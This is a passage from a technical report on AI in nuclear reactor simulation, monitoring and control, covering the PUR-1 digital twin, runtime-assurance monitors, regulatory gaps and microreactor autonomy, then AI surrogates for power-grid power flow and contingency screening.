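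Keeping a record of the discrepancies after correcting them would show which kinds of error recur and whether a new model has introduced others. The department's reviewers could also use the record to find chapters that needed many corrections, which they could not identify from the final version alone, and examine them more closely.

The person responsible for a claim should be able to explain why it is true and have the authority to delay the document if it is not. One signature on the cover of a 208-page draft is not enough, because nobody can tell which statements the signer checked. Documenting a check of every sentence would take more work than the AI saves, so a graded approach makes sense. Safety limits, shutdown systems and accident assumptions need a full record of the checks, while an editor can review low-risk material such as the description of the parking lot.

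## Learned models in reactor simulation, monitoring and control

The protection that AI at a reactor needs depends mainly on how far an error can travel before somebody or something stops it. A reviewer may have weeks to find a wrong number in a draft safety document. But nobody has time to check the commands of a learned controller that moves a reactor's control rods every second, so engineers have to build the protection into the plant. Most AI at reactors is further removed from the equipment than such a controller.

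### Four uses, in order of consequence

| Use | What an error could cause | Protection that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate for design studies | Engineers choose a design with less margin than they think | Full simulations, experiments, safety review before construction |
| Digital twin that detects faults | Staff miss a fault, or get so many false alarms that they ignore a real one | Ordinary alarms, inspections, automatic shutdown |
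| Advice to operators | An operator makes a wrong move, or a right one too late | Training and procedures, automatic shutdown |
| Automatic control | Power or temperature heads for a limit before anyone can react | Limits on the controller, automatic shutdown, the reactor's physical design |

The reactor protection system compares a few measurements with fixed limits and automatically shuts down the reactor by inserting the control rods when any measurement exceeds its limit. It is the main backup for the last three uses, but it is independent only if it has its own sensors and takes no input from the AI. It protects less against a bad surrogate, because engineers may have used the surrogate to choose the shutdown limits.

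For design work, *GURU* (2026) sensibly proposes using learned models to rank the options and basing the decision on validated physics. Its most demanding test case is a digital twin of a microreactor small enough for a helicopter to carry. The twin has to combine neutron behavior, heat flow, mechanical stress, shielding and the response of the control drums, and an error in any of the connections between them could affect safety.

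The physics check matters because a search for the best design favors designs that the surrogate wrongly predicts will perform well. Suppose 1,000 candidate designs all have a true peak temperature of 1,100 °C, and the surrogate's errors are random, with a standard deviation of 20 °C and no bias. The design with the lowest predicted temperature will on average appear about 65 °C cooler than it is. A full simulation of that design would expose the error. A good design that the surrogate ranked too low would never get a full simulation, but that mistake would cost money without making the reactor less safe.

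### The digital twin of Purdue's reactor

PUR-1 is a small teaching and research reactor at Purdue University, with 16 fuel elements and three control rods in a pool of water. It was the first US reactor licensed to run with fully digital controls, which makes live data easy to collect. Theos, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin*, describe a twin that follows the reactor in real time:

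1. The reactor's control system, which handles more than 2,000 signals, sends measurements to the twin over a one-way link.
2. Software filters out noise and fills in missing values.
3. Surrogates estimate how close the reactor is to a steady chain reaction and how many neutrons are passing through each part of the core (the *neutron flux*). A simpler set of physics equations predicts the power.
4. The twin displays the results and can recommend actions to the operator.

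The whole cycle has to finish within a second. A full neutron simulation took two hours at first and still takes about 18 minutes after tuning, so the twin needs surrogates. The flux surrogate is a neural network that takes the positions of the three control rods and one test rod and returns the flux at a million points. Its training data came from about 2,500 simulation runs with the rods at different heights.

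Theos and colleagues checked the models separately and then together. To measure the real flux, they placed more than 60 gold foils at the edge of the core and used the foils' radioactivity to work out how many neutrons had hit them. To test the whole twin, they twice took the reactor from zero to 10% power, then to 65%, then back to zero.

| Model | Compared with | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
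| Full neutron simulation | Gold foils | 6.75% |
| Flux surrogate | Full simulation | 3.62%, but up to 70% in places |
| Flux surrogate | Gold foils | 17.81% |
| Power equations alone | Recorded reactor power | 6.89% |
| Whole twin | Reactor power during the test cycles | 9.2% |

A developer who tested the flux surrogate only on simulated data would report an error of 3.62%. The surrogate's error against the foils is five times as large, and the simulation's own error explains only part of the gap. The simulation was within 6.75% of the foils on average, so the surrogate must differ from the simulation by roughly 11% at those positions, about three times the average difference over the core. This is probably because the foils were at the edge, one of the places where Theos and colleagues found the surrogate's largest errors.

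The twin's 9.2% error in power narrowly meets the team's target of more than 90% accuracy. That accuracy is good enough for a display, especially since the operator can compare the predicted power with the measured one, but it would be a poor basis for running the reactor close to a limit. Predictions of the flux deep inside the core are harder to check because there is no instrument reading to compare them with.

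Some errors are also hard to relate to safety. The *multiplication factor*, $k$, is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the previous one, and it equals 1 when power is steady. In PUR-1, about 0.75% of the neutrons appear after a delay, which makes the reactor controllable. If $k$ rose above 1.0075, power could grow too fast for control rods to manage.

Theos and colleagues give the typical error of their surrogate for $k$ as 0.0097, which is larger than that safety margin of 0.0075 if the error is in units of $k$. But their $R^2$ of 0.9988 would then imply that $k$ varied by about 0.28 between test cases, far more than rod movements would plausibly cause. The reported error is probably for rescaled values, and the error in $k$ itself is smaller. An operator would need that error as a fraction of the safety margin.

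### Unfamiliar states

The PUR-1 twin looks for trouble by comparing each new measurement with a prediction. If $\nu$ is the difference between them and $S$ its expected variance, the basic rule is to raise an alarm when

$$\frac{\nu^2}{S} > 3.84.$$

Random noise alone exceeds this threshold 5% of the time. At one check a second, that would cause about 180 false alarms an hour, so the twin can count alarms over time to detect a persistent rise. This helps distinguish a brief change of power from a lasting fault, but it delays the warning.

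Such an alarm means the measurement and the model disagree. The cause could be a broken sensor, lost data, a cyberattack or a mistake in the model, and an operator would respond differently to each. The twin also has a classifier that sorts events into normal, abnormal and cyber-related, but a standard classifier has to put a new kind of event into one of its categories.

The surrogate for $k$ provides a more useful warning. It is a *Gaussian process*, a method that supplies an error bar with each prediction, and the error bar normally widens as the inputs move away from the training data. It does not account for changes in quantities that are not inputs. For example, PUR-1 has tubes at the edge of the core where researchers irradiate samples. If a sample absorbs many neutrons, the flux around it falls, but the rod positions may hardly change. In that case, a surrogate that takes only rod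 positions would give nearly the same prediction and error bar as it would without the sample.

Theos and colleagues recommend regularly checking the model against new measurements, and recalibrating or retraining it where needed, because the reactor may move outside the conditions in the training data.

### Whether the AI can move anything

The twin cannot send commands to PUR-1's own control system because the one-way link physically blocks them. The twin can send commands to a separate test rod in the reactor pool. The rod contains indium foils and changes the neutron population slightly when it moves. Because this effect is small, the researchers can test automatic controllers on a real reactor while limiting the harm they could do. In the test cycles, the twin only provided decision support to the operators.

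Theos and colleagues follow a classification in which a true digital twin exchanges data in both directions, while a "digital shadow" only receives it. By that standard, the system is a shadow of the reactor and a twin only of the test rod. For safety, the shadow is better until there is more reason to trust the models.

According to *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (2025), the first trial of real-time anomaly detection on a research reactor used the digital twin of Idaho State University's AGN-201. That twin also combined Gaussian processes and other learned models with physics. Idaho National Laboratory's MAGNET test bed uses electric heaters instead of nuclear fuel, and its planned twin is meant for studying remote monitoring and unsupervised operation. A bad command there could damage equipment but could not cause a nuclear accident, so it is a good place to test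 a controller first. Theos and colleagues note that most academic twins rely on simulated or out-of-date data because live reactor data are rarely available.

### A learned controller with a simple monitor

Power companies increasingly want reactors to raise and lower their output as demand changes, but most nuclear plants were not designed to do this. One way to control these changes is *model predictive control*, in which software simulates the effects of many possible control rod movements and picks the best one within the safety limits, but the calculation is slow. *Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning* (2026) trains a network to imitate such a controller for a reactor core in much less computing time. Treating fast and slow processes separately improved the network's performance and its compliance with the limits.

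Even with better compliance, a copy is not guaranteed to stay within the limits, because it has learned what the original controller did in the training examples, while the original checks the limits every time it chooses a movement. *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025) makes a similar point about larger models, arguing that plausible numbers are not enough for reactor control, where sensor data and safety margins must act as hard constraints.

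Engineers can impose such constraints from outside the network, in an arrangement known as *runtime assurance*:

1. Sensors send measurements separately to the learned controller and to a monitor.
2. The controller proposes a rod movement.
3. The monitor calculates the highest power that could follow if the fallback had to take over at the next check.
4. If that power is within the limit, the movement goes ahead. If not, the fallback takes over and inserts a rod at a fixed speed.
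5. The fallback stays in charge until the reactor is back in its normal range and an operator returns control to the network.
6. The reactor protection system, with its own sensors, shuts the reactor down if power reaches the limit anyway.

Suppose power must stay below a limit $L$. If $p$ is the measured power, $e$ the largest possible sensor error, $r$ the rate at which power would rise, $\Delta t$ the time to the next check and $\tau$ the time the fallback needs to stop a rise, the monitor approves a movement only if

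$$p + e + r(\Delta t + \tau) \le L.$$

For example, a monitor might enforce a limit of 110% of full power, with a sensor error of up to 2 percentage points, checks every second and a fallback that needs 3 seconds. Power could therefore rise for 4 seconds before the fallback finishes. At a measured 100%, a rise of 1 point a second could take power to 100 + 2 + 4 = 106%, so the monitor approves it. A rise of 3 points a second could take power to 114%, so the monitor blocks it.

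If the reactor starts in a safe state and the assumptions hold, power can never pass 110%, whatever the network outputs. Each approval leaves enough room for the fallback to stop the rise in power after the next check. An engineer can verify this by checking one line of arithmetic and a simple fallback, without understanding the network.

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the numbers in the formula. If one of them is wrong, the same approved movement, with a rise of 1 point a second, has different results.

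| Fault | Monitor's worst case | Actual worst case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 106% | 106% |
| Sensor reads 8 points too low | 106% | 112% |
| Rod raises power three times as fast as the monitor's model predicts | 106% | 114% |
| Fallback needs 8 seconds instead of 3 | 106% | 111% |

The threefold rod error is exaggerated, but the problem is real. Theos and colleagues attribute much of their twin's error in power to possible mistakes in the curves relating rod position to its effect. A careful engineer would widen the allowances, though this would block some harmless movements.

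The monitor also protects only against the hazards in its formula. A limit on total power does not prevent a local hot spot or wear from thousands of small rod movements. The controller and the monitor cannot safely share a sensor, because a single bad reading would then cause the controller to issue the wrong command and the monitor to approve it.

PUR-1's predictive controller for the test rod has limits on power, the rate of power change and the rod's effect. These limits are useful, but they are part of the controller's own calculation, so an error in its model would affect both the choice of movement and the check on it. When data packets go missing, the twin can give the controller predicted measurements instead of real ones. This is reasonable for a few seconds, but a monitor should increase $e$ with every second of missing data so that the fallback takes over before the predictions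 drift too far.

### How much a clean test record proves

Testing a controller enough to justify running it without a monitor could take years. As with GridFM's scenarios, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after $n$ independent trials without a failure is about $3/n$. Showing that a controller fails less than once in 10,000 cycles of startup, operation and shutdown therefore requires about 30,000 cycles without a failure. If a cycle takes four hours, that is almost 14 years of continuous testing. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 47,000 cycles.

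The PUR-1 test consisted of two cycles. Even if both count as complete successes, a failure rate as high as 78% would remain possible. Theos and colleagues were testing accuracy and speed, not reliability, and their results are not good evidence that such a twin rarely fails.

Simulated trials are much faster. At ten seconds each, 30,000 would take three and a half days. But they are not fully independent, because they share the simulation's errors. If every simulated cycle uses the same wrong rod curve, all 30,000 count as only one test of that curve.

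The trials also have to be representative. Suppose a sensor sticks in one cycle out of 10,000. A random sample of 30,000 cycles would contain about three with a stuck sensor, which is too few to learn how the controller handles the fault. Testers can induce the fault hundreds of times, but then they have to multiply the failure rate in those tests by how often the fault occurs in real operation, which they may not know.

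Adding a monitor reduces the testing needed by splitting the safety claim in two. If the controller proposes something dangerous in fewer than one cycle in 1,000, and the monitor misses fewer than one dangerous proposal in 100, then a dangerous proposal gets past the monitor in fewer than one cycle in 100,000. Testing the first claim takes about 3,000 cycles with no dangerous proposals, and testing the second takes about 300 deliberately dangerous proposals. Testing the combined system directly would take 300,000 cycles. Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the monitor is no more likely to miss a proposal when the controller has failed. A shared sensor would break that condition, so analysts have to show separately that the controller and monitor have no common cause of failure.

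### Principles from three regulators

The nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States similarly wrote in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) that most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to provide significant assurance of safety. They added that no method existed to quantify the failure probability of an AI component. Assurance therefore has to come from the design of the system around the component.

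They sort AI by how serious a failure would be and how much the system does without people. The two categories with serious consequences differ in whether anyone can check the output in time. An AI tool that helps design a safety system leaves time for checking, so it needs a robust verification process. An AI control algorithm may not leave that time, so either the AI must work properly or a more robust system must limit the consequences of a failure.

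Their main engineering advice is to keep things simple. In many cases, the best way to manage AI failures may be to pair the AI with the simplest technology that can prevent harm, such as a conventional system that restricts its outputs, which is the same idea as the monitor. They also recommend the long-standing nuclear practice of using several independent layers of defense, so that safety never depends on a single layer. They expect AI to be very hard to justify where the consequences are very serious and no conventional system could intervene.

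Some failures affect the reactor indirectly. In one of their examples, an AI system analyzes maintenance records and recommends less turbine maintenance. The turbine then trips more often, each trip can shut down the reactor, and the safety systems have to work more often than they should. A plant might have classified that AI system as unimportant to safety.

The document also describes the limits of human supervision. Operators can memorize the logic of a conventional control circuit and notice when it misbehaves, but they cannot do this with a neural network. Some will distrust the network and second-guess every action, while others will trust it completely after months without a problem and no longer be an effective backup. Designers should therefore decide in advance how to recognize that a person needs to take over, how control passes to that person, and when it may return to the AI.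 A person is too slow to be the immediate fallback for a controller that acts every second, and can only take over after an automatic fallback has made the reactor safe.

The three regulators do not oppose AI where it reduces risk. A robot that handles radioactive material in a sealed glove box could spare workers a radiation dose, and that benefit may justify the small chance that it damages the box. But the principles contain no numerical criteria, and the document states that they are neither requirements nor guidance.

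### Gaps in the US rules

The NRC commissioned Southwest Research Institute to assess whether its rules were adequate for AI. The institute reviewed the regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to meet those regulations. Its October 2024 report identified potential gaps in 71 guides. The gaps fall into eight categories, which Nuclear Engineering International explains.

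| Category | Potential gap |
|---|---|
| Manual actions | Guides assume that a person performs the task |
| Special computations | Too little guidance on judging calculations made with AI |
| Testing before operation | AI may need extra tests, including of malfunctions and fail-safe design |
| Control room conditions | Rules keep the room fit for people, who may not be there |
| Periodic testing and monitoring | Guides assume that people do it (the largest category) |
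| Safety-related software | Existing guides apply but may need additions for AI |
| Radiation safety | Only certified professionals may do some tasks |
| Training and human factors | Unclear whether operators must learn tasks the AI performs, or how control returns to them |

Most regulations state what has to happen without specifying a method, so they allow for the use of AI. Rules on emergency core cooling and on the fracture of reactor materials are exceptions, because they call for physics-based models. A purely learned surrogate could not replace the official calculation under these rules, though engineers could still use one to decide which cases to calculate.

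The institute also wanted fail-safe designs to detect inputs very different from the training data, detect abnormal outputs and stop errors from spreading. PUR-1's alarms and error bars partly provide the first two, and a monitor with a fallback provides the third.

The NRC has so far chosen guidance over new rules. In February 2025, Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025) reported that the agency was considering more specific requirements. By September, a staff working group favored a range of guides for particular uses, according to *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025). Its least preferred options included new rulemaking, relying on industry standards and doing nothing. Dennis, an NRC data scientist, acknowledged that without guidance, applicants and reviewers find it difficult to judge whether an application is complete.

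In November 2026, the NRC still described its framework as "generally sufficient" for AI, with some areas that may need clarification. Argonne, Sandia and the NRC have done a trial safety evaluation of machine learning that monitors equipment condition, and they presented a draft report in March 2026, according to the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops*. The three-regulator principles have not become binding. The follow-up that the NRC is working on with France and Germany concerns software that reads event reports, not reactor control.

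Stephen Saunders, a communications analyst, argues in an opinion piece for Fierce Network that the NRC made a mistake by treating AI as ordinary software. He welcomes the agency's newer research but fears it is losing the capacity to use that research, since the administration proposed cutting its 2027 budget by about 8% and eliminating nearly 200 positions. His criticism of how the NRC treats AI is only partly fair. A rule that requires proof of safety applies to a neural network as much as to a valve, and a regulator can reject an application that lacks such proof. But the NRC has not yet decided what counts as proof for learned controllers, and losing staff would make that harder.

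### Autonomous microreactors

These questions are becoming urgent because of microreactors, which typically generate 20 megawatts of electricity or less. In May 2026, the NRC proposed new rules for them, called Part 57. The NRC says applicants could include features for remote or autonomous operation, and staffing requirements could reflect a smaller role for operators. The law firm Pillsbury expects licensing to take as little as 6 to 12 months.

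The proposal was probably not yet final in late October. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described the separate rule on using data from government reactor demonstrations as the first major reactor change finalized under the President's 2025 order.

The economic case for autonomy is strong. Keeping one control room position staffed around the clock takes about five full-time workers, so two positions would take ten, at a cost of perhaps $1.5 million a year. For a 5-megawatt reactor running 90% of the time, that adds about $38 to the cost of each megawatt-hour. For a 1,200-megawatt plant with ten times as many operators, the added cost would be less than $2. Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* argues that operator requirements designed for large plants can become a main source of cost at small ones. Operators may also be hard to recruit at remote sites,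 where microreactors would be most useful.

There is also a safety argument. According to Power Magazine, many reactor designs remove heat through gravity and natural convection and need little or no operator action when something goes wrong. Reviewers could then concentrate on the worst conceivable accident, and one licensed operator might oversee a whole fleet.

However, no commercial microreactor was operating worldwide when the draft rule came out, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Top US Nuclear Regulator Is Rewriting Its Rules*. A learned controller for one would have to train mostly on simulations, with no operating history to check them against. A fleet would build that history quickly, since 100 identical reactors accumulate 30,000 reactor-days in 300 days. But the first reactors would have to run without it, and all 100 would share any flaw in the controller.

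Shared flaws also weaken the plan for one operator per fleet. If 20 reactors each need half an hour of attention a month, at random times, the operator is busy less than 2% of the time. But a faulty software update could make all 20 need attention in the same minute. Remote operation also requires a communications link that attackers could target. The NRC recorded that a participant at a public meeting on Part 57 asked whether existing cybersecurity protections would remain.

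Much of the disagreement comes from treating autonomy and AI as the same thing. A reactor that stays safe without human action may need only a conventional automatic controller, not a learned one. Passive safety is a good argument for having fewer operators, but it supports using AI only indirectly, by limiting what a bad command can do. The benefits of the AI itself would be mostly commercial, such as following demand more closely or spotting worn equipment earlier.

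Part 53, another set of rules for new reactors, took effect in April 2026 and has a category for plants whose safety does not depend on operators. Under eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*, such a plant must meet its safety limits without human action and rely on features that credible human errors cannot disable. These criteria do not mention errors by a learned controller.

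A developer could apply the same test to the controller by assuming that it sends the worst command the equipment can carry out, at the worst moment, and checking whether the reactor stays within its limits. Physically restricting how far and how fast the control drums can turn would make it easier to prove that it does. If the reactor passes, a controller error may cause an outage or extra wear but not an accident, and the developer does not need 30,000 clean trials to make the safety case. If it fails, safety without operators would depend on the monitor, the fallback and the shutdown system, which would need the full evidence that regulators require for any other safety equipment.

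## AI in power grid planning and operation

Unlike a reactor, a power grid cannot be made safe by shutting it down, because a shutdown is the accident its operators are trying to prevent. If operators stop trusting an AI tool, they have to keep the grid running without it, sometimes with only minutes to act. How far they can rely on AI therefore depends on how quickly they can check its answers and how well they can work without them.

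### Balance and the loss of one component

Grids store little energy, so generators must produce what customers use, second by second. A mismatch changes the grid's frequency, which is normally 60 hertz in North America. When demand exceeds supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. Automatic controls respond within seconds. Operators then call on reserve power plants and, as a last resort, disconnect customers.

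On February 15, 2021, Texas grid operators faced record cold that pushed demand to 69 gigawatts just as frozen power plants were failing. Winter demand there typically peaks at 57 gigawatts, and the extreme case was 67, according to Kroposki's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025).

Having enough power in total does not guarantee that the lines can deliver it. A *power flow* calculation works out how electricity spreads through the network. The inputs are the demand and generation at each *bus* (a point where lines, generators or customers connect), and the unknowns are the voltages. At bus $i$, the power entering the network is

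$$P_i = V_i \sum_j V_j \left[ G_{ij}\cos(\theta_i-\theta_j) + B_{ij}\sin(\theta_i-\theta_j) \right],$$

where $V$ is the size of the voltage, $\theta$ its angle, and $G$ and $B$ describe the lines. A similar equation covers *reactive power*, which flows back and forth without doing useful work but supports the voltage. The solver guesses the voltages, calculates how far each bus is out of balance, corrects the guess, and repeats until the imbalance is negligible. If it cannot find a solution, that is itself a warning that the grid may be close to collapse.

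Engineers often use a faster linear version, the *DC approximation*, in which the flow on a line is the angle difference divided by the line's reactance. It ignores reactive power and voltage problems. *Optimal power flow* is the harder task of finding the cheapest generator outputs that satisfy the equations and keep every line, voltage and generator within its limits.

Operators must also prepare for sudden failures. Under the *N-1 rule*, the grid must keep working after the loss of any single major component. Suppose two identical lines, each able to carry 500 megawatts, supply a city that uses 600. Each normally carries 300, but if one fails, the other will have to carry all 600 and will overload. To satisfy the rule, operators must run at least 100 megawatts of generation inside the city, even if power from outside is cheaper. Engineers call each possible failure a *contingency*, and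 they test it by removing the component from the model and recalculating the flows.

### Years for planners, minutes for operators

Planners decide what to build and what may connect to the grid. An *interconnection study*, for example, checks whether a proposed power plant would overload the grid. The study can take months or years, so engineers have time to rerun any important case with a conventional solver. They are under pressure to work faster because electricity demand is growing faster than supply, as Robb (2026) told Congress on behalf of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). An undetected mistake can be expensive because a badly placed transmission line stays in place for decades.

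Operators have much less time than planners. They must reassess the grid at least every half hour, and conditions can change faster than that. Some events happen too fast for people to respond. *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* (Cuthrell, 2026) reported that NERC issued its highest-level alert about data centers and other large computing loads in May 2026. In some events, more than 1,000 megawatts of computing load disappeared within seconds. A screening tool can help with such an event only if operators ran it beforehand and left enough margin.

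The Genesis Mission aims to make grid decisions 20 to 100 times faster, which would let planners study more cases and give operators an answer before the grid changes. A European test grid with 1,354 buses has 1,751 single-line contingencies, which is manageable, but about 1.5 million possible pairs of failures. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) reports a time of 12 milliseconds per check on a smaller grid. At that speed, one processor would take about five hours to check every pair.

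### A learned power flow solver

A surrogate avoids most of the iteration. Puech, Mazzonelli and colleagues (2026), in *GENCO*, describe one of the most complete examples, from IBM, the Canadian utility Hydro-Québec and several universities, with a coauthor at Brookhaven. It belongs to the open-source GridFM project and works as follows:

1. The program represents the grid as a graph, with buses and generators as nodes and lines as links.
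2. A neural network passes information between neighboring nodes and predicts the voltage at each bus.
3. Ordinary physics formulas convert the voltages into flows and calculate how far each bus is out of balance.
4. The network receives these imbalances and adjusts its prediction.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, it returns the last prediction.

GENCO differs from a conventional solver mainly in the last step. A conventional solver continues until the imbalance is below a set tolerance or reports that it has failed, whereas GENCO stops at a preset point and always returns an answer.

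Puech and colleagues timed GENCO against a conventional solver running on an 84-core processor, a fairer test than the common comparison between a neural network on a fast graphics processor and a solver on a single core. GENCO's smallest version was still 28 to 29 times faster on grids of 2,000 and 10,000 buses, but only about twice as fast at 500 buses and slower at 14. The DC approximation was faster than GENCO on every grid, with a similar imbalance in active power on the two largest. On large grids, GENCO's advantage over the DC approximation is that it also provides voltages and reactive power.

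The model's average accuracy is excellent on familiar cases and poor on others. On a standard 118-bus grid used for training, the average imbalance was 0.27 megavolt-amperes (MVA, a unit that combines active and reactive power). It rose to 22 MVA on the same grid near its stability limit. On unfamiliar grids, it was 49 MVA with 57 buses and 870 MVA per bus with 500 buses, which makes the latter result useless. Even on the familiar grid, the largest errors often exceeded several times the average power at a bus. Puech and colleagues report these figures but leave to later work how many cases have such large errors, which would be one of the first things to find out for a safety decision.

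### Cheap answers that break the limits

Researchers often judge a surrogate for optimal power flow by its *cost gap*, the difference between the cost of its solution and the true minimum. *Benchmarking a Grid Foundation Model for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Kemabonta, Ombuki and Abdelnour, 2026) checks whether the solutions are also physically possible. It tests GridSFM, a foundation model from Microsoft, on 500 scenarios for a synthetic grid covering Texas, both as released and after fine-tuning on up to 1,000 solved examples from that grid.

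| Version | Typical cost gap | Typical largest imbalance at one bus | Scenarios with an overloaded line |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 5.36% | 648 MW | 100% |
| 10 examples | 0.87% | 164 MW | 99.8% |
| 100 examples | 0.44% | 89 MW | 24.1% |
| 1,000 examples | 1.36% | 56 MW | 17.9% |
| Conventional solver | Reference | Under 0.001 MW | 0% |

Despite a cost gap of only 0.44%, the solution includes 89 megawatts of power that no generator supplies, roughly the average demand of 70,000 homes. The cost gap does not reveal this error because cost depends on the generators' outputs, which can be nearly right even when the predicted voltages imply power flows that do not match them. On a smaller synthetic grid for South Carolina, every version overloaded at least one line in every scenario.

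A standard neural network's outputs are not guaranteed to satisfy the power flow equations. Training may penalize imbalances, but this only reduces them on average. GENCO calculates reactive power at generators from the equations, which eliminates that part of the imbalance, but its internal feedback does not include line limits. It also has no hard cap on reactive power, so a generator can slightly exceed its range. *LUMINA* (2026), which presents a foundation model and a benchmark for neural surrogates, sensibly reports imbalances and line violations alongside prediction error.

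GridSFM also estimates whether a scenario has a solution. Kemabonta and colleagues found this estimate of little use as a warning. The conventional solver failed on two Texas scenarios, and no version of GridSFM flagged either one. On South Carolina, the released version flagged all 500 scenarios, although the solver had failed on only 12.

### New lines and heavier loads

*Generalization Testing of Grid Foundation Models for Power Flow* (Jolotia and Pareek, 2026) tests GENCO, LUMINA and GridSFM progressively further from their training data by changing the grid, raising the load, and using entirely new grids. The baseline is the DC approximation, which a useful model should at least beat.

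Adding a line caused larger errors than removing one. A fine-tuned GENCO had up to 5.5 times its usual imbalance after outages and up to 20 times after additions, though it still beat the DC approximation. Training on more than 10,000 examples did not further reduce the error on the modified grids. Additions probably caused larger errors because GENCO's training data include outages but no new lines. If a connection between two buses has strength $b$, an outage reduces it to 0, and any mixture of the two lies between 0 and $b$. A second identical line raises it to $2b$, which is outside that range.

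GridSFM gave a more alarming result on a 2,000-bus grid. Jolotia and Pareek solved the power flow from its generator settings, which is a fairer use of the model than accepting its voltages. After they added a heavily loaded short line, the three nearest generators exceeded their reactive power limits by an average of 482% of their full range, up from 23%. The cost error stayed at 1.1%, so an engineer monitoring only cost would have missed the problem.

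This weakness matters for interconnection studies because they assess additions to the grid. A planner could reasonably use these models to rank outages on the existing grid, but the evidence does not support using them to approve a new line or plant without a conventional study.

LUMINA's inputs leave out the electrical properties of each line, so its answer did not change when Jolotia and Pareek made some lines several times longer. On the 118-bus grid, its error went from one fifth of the DC approximation's error to almost twice as large. The imbalance in its answer stayed at 136 megawatts throughout, so monitoring that number would not have warned an operator.

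Operators most need help when load is heavy. In Texas, the 2021 peak was 21% above a typical winter peak. For the 2,000-bus grid, LUMINA's training data include loads only up to 1% above normal, while GridSFM's include loads up to 20% above normal. A 21% increase would bring that grid to about 92% of its maximum load, and at 90% and above, none of LUMINA's answers led to a workable power flow. GridSFM stayed usable up to the maximum, but it also returned answers at 110% of the maximum, where no solution exists.

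Testing a model for consistency takes less work because it needs no correct answer for comparison. Peng and Nair (2026), in *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence*, rewrote the description of a grid in 13 ways that leave the physics unchanged, such as renumbering the buses or splitting one generator into two smaller ones. A consistent model should give the same answer each time. All 17 model configurations failed at least six of the tests. Fifteen were untrained networks, included to see whether a design is consistent by construction, and the other two were the trained models GridSFM and LUMINA. GridSFM failed partly because its software chooses certain reference buses by their position in the file.

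The tolerance in these tests was very strict, and two different answers can both be safe, so a failed test does not prove that a configuration is unsafe. But every configuration failed at least four tests even when the tolerance was a thousand times looser. A utility updating its grid database would not want the dispatch to change because someone sorted a table differently. It could run these tests in an afternoon before starting a months-long trial.

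### Projection, worst-case bounds and physics checks

One remedy is *projection*, which replaces the network's answer $\hat u$ with the nearest answer that obeys the rules:

$$\min_u \ \lVert u - \hat u \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to the power flow equations and all limits.}$$

Projection gives a feasible result if the calculation succeeds, but it is itself an optimization with the same difficult equations, so it uses up some of the time that the neural network saved. Simple limits are easier to enforce. GENCO passes each predicted generator output through a function that keeps it within the allowed range, which takes almost no computing. This guarantees that each generator stays within its own range, but it does not balance the grid.

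*GridSFM* (2026), the model's own paper, proposes both projection and *warm starting*, in which the network supplies only the first guess for a conventional solver. The solver still enforces every limit, but the gains in speed are small. Kemabonta and colleagues found that with the best-trained version, the solver ran 1.55 times as fast on South Carolina and 1.12 times as fast on Texas, though the Texas result could be chance. Starting from the DC approximation, which needs no training, gave speedups of 1.48 and 1.17. Even starting from the correct answer gave only 1.49 and 1.17, so a better network would probably not help much with this solver.

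Another approach is to calculate the worst error a network can make. For a set $D$ of possible demands, an analyst searches for

$$\max_{d \in D} \left[ \text{flow}(d) - \text{limit} \right],$$

where the flow on a line is the one that results from the network's decision. In a common type of network, each unit is either off or linear, so a solver can work through the combinations and prove that no demand in $D$ causes a larger overload. If the worst overload is 12 megawatts, operators can hold back 12 megawatts of the line's capacity. Peng and Nair cite work by Venzke and colleagues that gives guarantees of this kind for networks using the DC approximation. The difficulty is that the number of combinations grows very quickly with the size of the network. The proof also covers only the equations and demands that the analyst included, so a bound for normal winters would not have covered Texas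 in 2021.

The most practical remedy for surrogate errors in contingency analysis is to use the surrogate only to choose which cases to calculate in full. An error in a flagged case then wastes a little computing time, and errors can be dangerous only in the cases that the surrogate skips.

### An illustrative contingency screen

As an illustration, suppose operators have 10,000 contingencies to check, of which 20 are dangerous. A surrogate model that catches 95% of the dangerous cases and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 19 dangerous cases, miss one, and flag about 100 harmless ones. The operators would then run physics checks on about 119 cases instead of 10,000.

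A more cautious threshold would miss fewer cases but flag more. The table assumes that each physics check takes one second on one processor.

| Screen | Physics checks | Time | Dangerous cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 2.8 hours | 0 |
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 1% | 119 | 2 minutes | 1 |
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 10% | 1,018 | 17 minutes | 0.2 on average |

Only one of the 9,881 skipped cases is dangerous, an error rate of about 0.01%. But that rate is a poor measure of the risk, because the missed case could start a blackout. And if the surrogate misjudges a particular transformer, it will probably do so in every run until somebody retrains it or the grid changes.

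Real screening tools can reach similar detection rates. *Admittance Sensitivity-Informed Modular GP for Scalable Topology-Adaptive Power-Flow Learning* (2026) reports that a surrogate model found 98% of voltage violations on grids of up to 300 buses, even with three components out of service. Because this figure counts violations, it does not convert directly into a share of dangerous outages. It also excludes overloaded lines.

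Randomly checking some of the skipped cases is a poor way to find a single missed case, because a thousand checks would have about a 10% chance of including it. Operators would do better to keep a list of the failures with the worst known consequences and check those every time, whatever the surrogate predicts.

### Auditing the skipped cases

Random checks are much better at detecting that a screen has become unreliable in general. Manoharan, of the Electric Power Research Institute, built a method around them that repeats four steps for each new state of the grid:

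1. A fast linear formula gives every contingency a danger score.
2. The program runs full power flows on a small random sample.
3. From the sample, it works out the highest score below which it can skip cases while keeping the share of dangerous ones under a chosen limit, with a chosen confidence.
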